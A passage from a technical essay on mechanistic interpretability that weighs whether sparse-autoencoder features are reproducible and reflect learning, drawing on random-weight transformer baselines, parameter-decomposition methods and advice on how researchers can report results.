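Dictionaries that compress equally well might share nothing except their description length. Their atoms would then be useful for describing the model without being part of it, and runs with different seeds should agree no more than chance. The GPT-2 results contradict this as a general account, since about half the latents in the main comparison reappeared in nearly every run.

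A core of atoms could be fixed while the rest are arbitrary. The dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues built from their most reproducible atoms supports this. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and did about as well on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. One can therefore choose a more reproducible dictionary without giving up much quality. But the atoms had to be selected deliberately, and minimizing the loss alone doesn't lead every run to this dictionary.

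The runs might share the subspaces. Bhalla and colleagues take this view of concepts that form curves or surfaces, and they connect it to why pushing activations along a single latent often steers a model badly. If the latent covers only one stretch of a curve, the push moves the activation off the curve instead of along it. Even if the runs do share the subspaces, optimizing a compression objective wouldn't necessarily recover them, because with enough weekday tokens, seven atoms score better than the plane that contains them.

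Finally, the dictionaries might agree because they describe the same text. Word statistics alone can arrange the months in a circle, and an SAE is trained only on a model's activations for some body of text. The SAE could therefore produce a compact and sensible list of features without capturing anything the model had learned.

### Features without learning

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in a second they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, and in a third they used the model from before its first training step. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh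 random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token was represented by different noise each time it appeared.

They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge which highlighted words in new examples actually activated the latent. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while those for the control were near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random weights. On the smallest models, the random versions scored lower.

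Random weights can preserve a lot of structure. If an activation is a sparse sum x = Dz and a layer multiplies it by a matrix W, the output is

Wx = (WD)z.

The dictionary has changed from D to WD, but the codes are the same, so they take no more bits. Real layers also have nonlinearities. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data through a small random network, the outputs still looked like sparse sums. Even random noise became easier to compress after passing through such a network. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the structure in random transformers comes mainly from the text or from the network.

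The latents do differ between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread increases in later layers, as expected if latents come to represent more abstract things. In random models it stays low, and many latents respond to only one or a few words. Dictionary size may help explain the high scores, because latents that respond to a single word are easy to describe. The SAE for the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 262,144 latents, about five for every token in the vocabulary. The SAE for the smallest model has 32,768, too few for every token to have its own.

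So good descriptions and good compression are not evidence that a model computes with the features. Heap and colleagues say this doesn't make SAEs on trained models uninformative, and they cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because concepts often come with rare words, which even a random network keeps apart. In chess, a fork need not be rare, and no single symbol marks it.

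Reproducibility seems to be a better test of learning, since Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no stable latents in an untrained GPT-2. But their dictionaries had only 16,384 latents for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, so runs on the untrained model may have produced different latents simply because each had to merge or leave out different tokens. If a dictionary of 100,000 latents were also reproducible on random weights, stability would be much weaker evidence of learning.

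### Compressing the weights instead

One response is to describe a model's computation instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by decomposing the model's weights. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the weights into components that add up to the original. For each input, as few components as possible should be enough to reproduce the output, and each component should involve as few directions and layers as possible. The paper motivates all three requirements by description length. A fact such as "the sky is blue" could be one component even if the model stores it across several layers.

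Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy models, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons. The method needs a lot of memory because every component is as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduces the memory needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads from one direction in the input and writes to one direction in the output.

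*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a later version of the method to a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed per token. The method requires that the subcomponents not needed for an input can be switched off, fully or partly, in any combination without changing the output. During training, a second optimizer searches for the combination that changes the output most.

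This requirement rules out tilings. Suppose a weight matrix copies the weekday plane unchanged, and we try to split the matrix into seven subcomponents, each of which reads and writes along one day's direction. On a Monday token, the Monday subcomponent alone gives the right output. But the other six also respond to Monday, because their directions overlap with it, and with all seven switched on the output is 3.5 times the correct size. An SAE has no comparable test, because its inactive latents are zero.

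The results fit this reasoning. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. By contrast, transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, used nearly all their latents at every size. The stable count is progress, but it doesn't yet show that the subcomponents are unique, because two runs could each use 6,800 and share none of them.

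The weekday plane shows how that could happen. Two subcomponents are enough to copy it, and each can be idle on one day if it reads a direction at right angles to that day's. Any two of the seven days can be the idle ones, which gives 21 possible pairs of subcomponents. Every pair adds up to the same map and is needed equally often, so the objective scores them equally and determines only their sum.

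Bushnaq and colleagues have a way of combining subcomponents into larger components, again based on description length. Each time a component is needed, it costs

log₂ K + α · r

bits, where K is the number of components, r is the component's rank and α is a weight that the researcher sets. With 10,000 components, this formula merges the two weekday subcomponents if α is below about 33 and keeps them apart if it is higher. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune α carefully and rarely used the merged components, since the subcomponents were mostly interpretable on their own.

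Several unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix, and a penalty on the number of subcomponents needed per input doesn't favor separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency, so that one subcomponent needed half the time is penalized more than two needed a quarter of the time each. They argue that an error in a common subcomponent does damage on more tokens, so its entries must be stored more precisely, which takes more bits. By the same argument, each weekday atom could be stored with about 1.4 fewer bits per entry than the vectors of the plane, which would lower the break-even point from 40,960 tokens to about 36,000.

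The faithfulness of the decomposition is also unclear. When the model runs on only the subcomponents that count as needed, its loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition withstands about 20 steps of the search for harmful combinations but not 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a strong enough search could add up harmless noise from many unused mechanisms until it changed the output. The required level of robustness is therefore another choice, and it affects which subcomponents count as needed.

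They also acknowledge a deeper problem, which is that they want a short description of what the model does with an input, and the length of the weights it uses is "merely a proxy measure" for that. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a method that uses a different proxy, reconstructing gradients instead of weights.

### What to report besides the loss

A search for a better dictionary, whether manual or automated, can easily lower the loss without teaching the researcher more about the model. A full bit count should state the code, the precision, and the amount and type of text. As the weekday example suggests, a researcher can check whether the preferred units change when each of these is varied, halving and doubling the numerical ones. If the units do change, the researcher can report which ones remain preferred throughout.

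A report should also compare the improvement with the spread between seeds. If a new method saves 5 bits per token but runs of the same method differ by 10, one comparison is weak evidence that it is better. If the runs differ by only 0.1 bits but share only half their atoms, the loss doesn't determine the other half. A report should therefore give both the average and the full distribution of agreement between runs for atoms, active latents and the subspaces that groups of atoms span.

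Searching for a different dictionary that compresses almost as well is a more demanding test than retraining with new seeds. Starting from the best dictionary, one can train a second to be as different as possible while keeping its description length within, say, 1% of the first. Atoms that remain in the second dictionary despite this training are much better candidates for canonical units than atoms that merely recurred in a few runs.

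Researchers should run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model, with a dictionary large enough to give every token its own atom. They should also keep at least one test out of the automated search. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they could make one of their reconstruction scores almost perfect by training on it, but that this wouldn't mean the decomposition had captured more of the model. The same would happen to any score the search can optimize, including agreement between seeds, which a method can raise by always starting from the same atoms.
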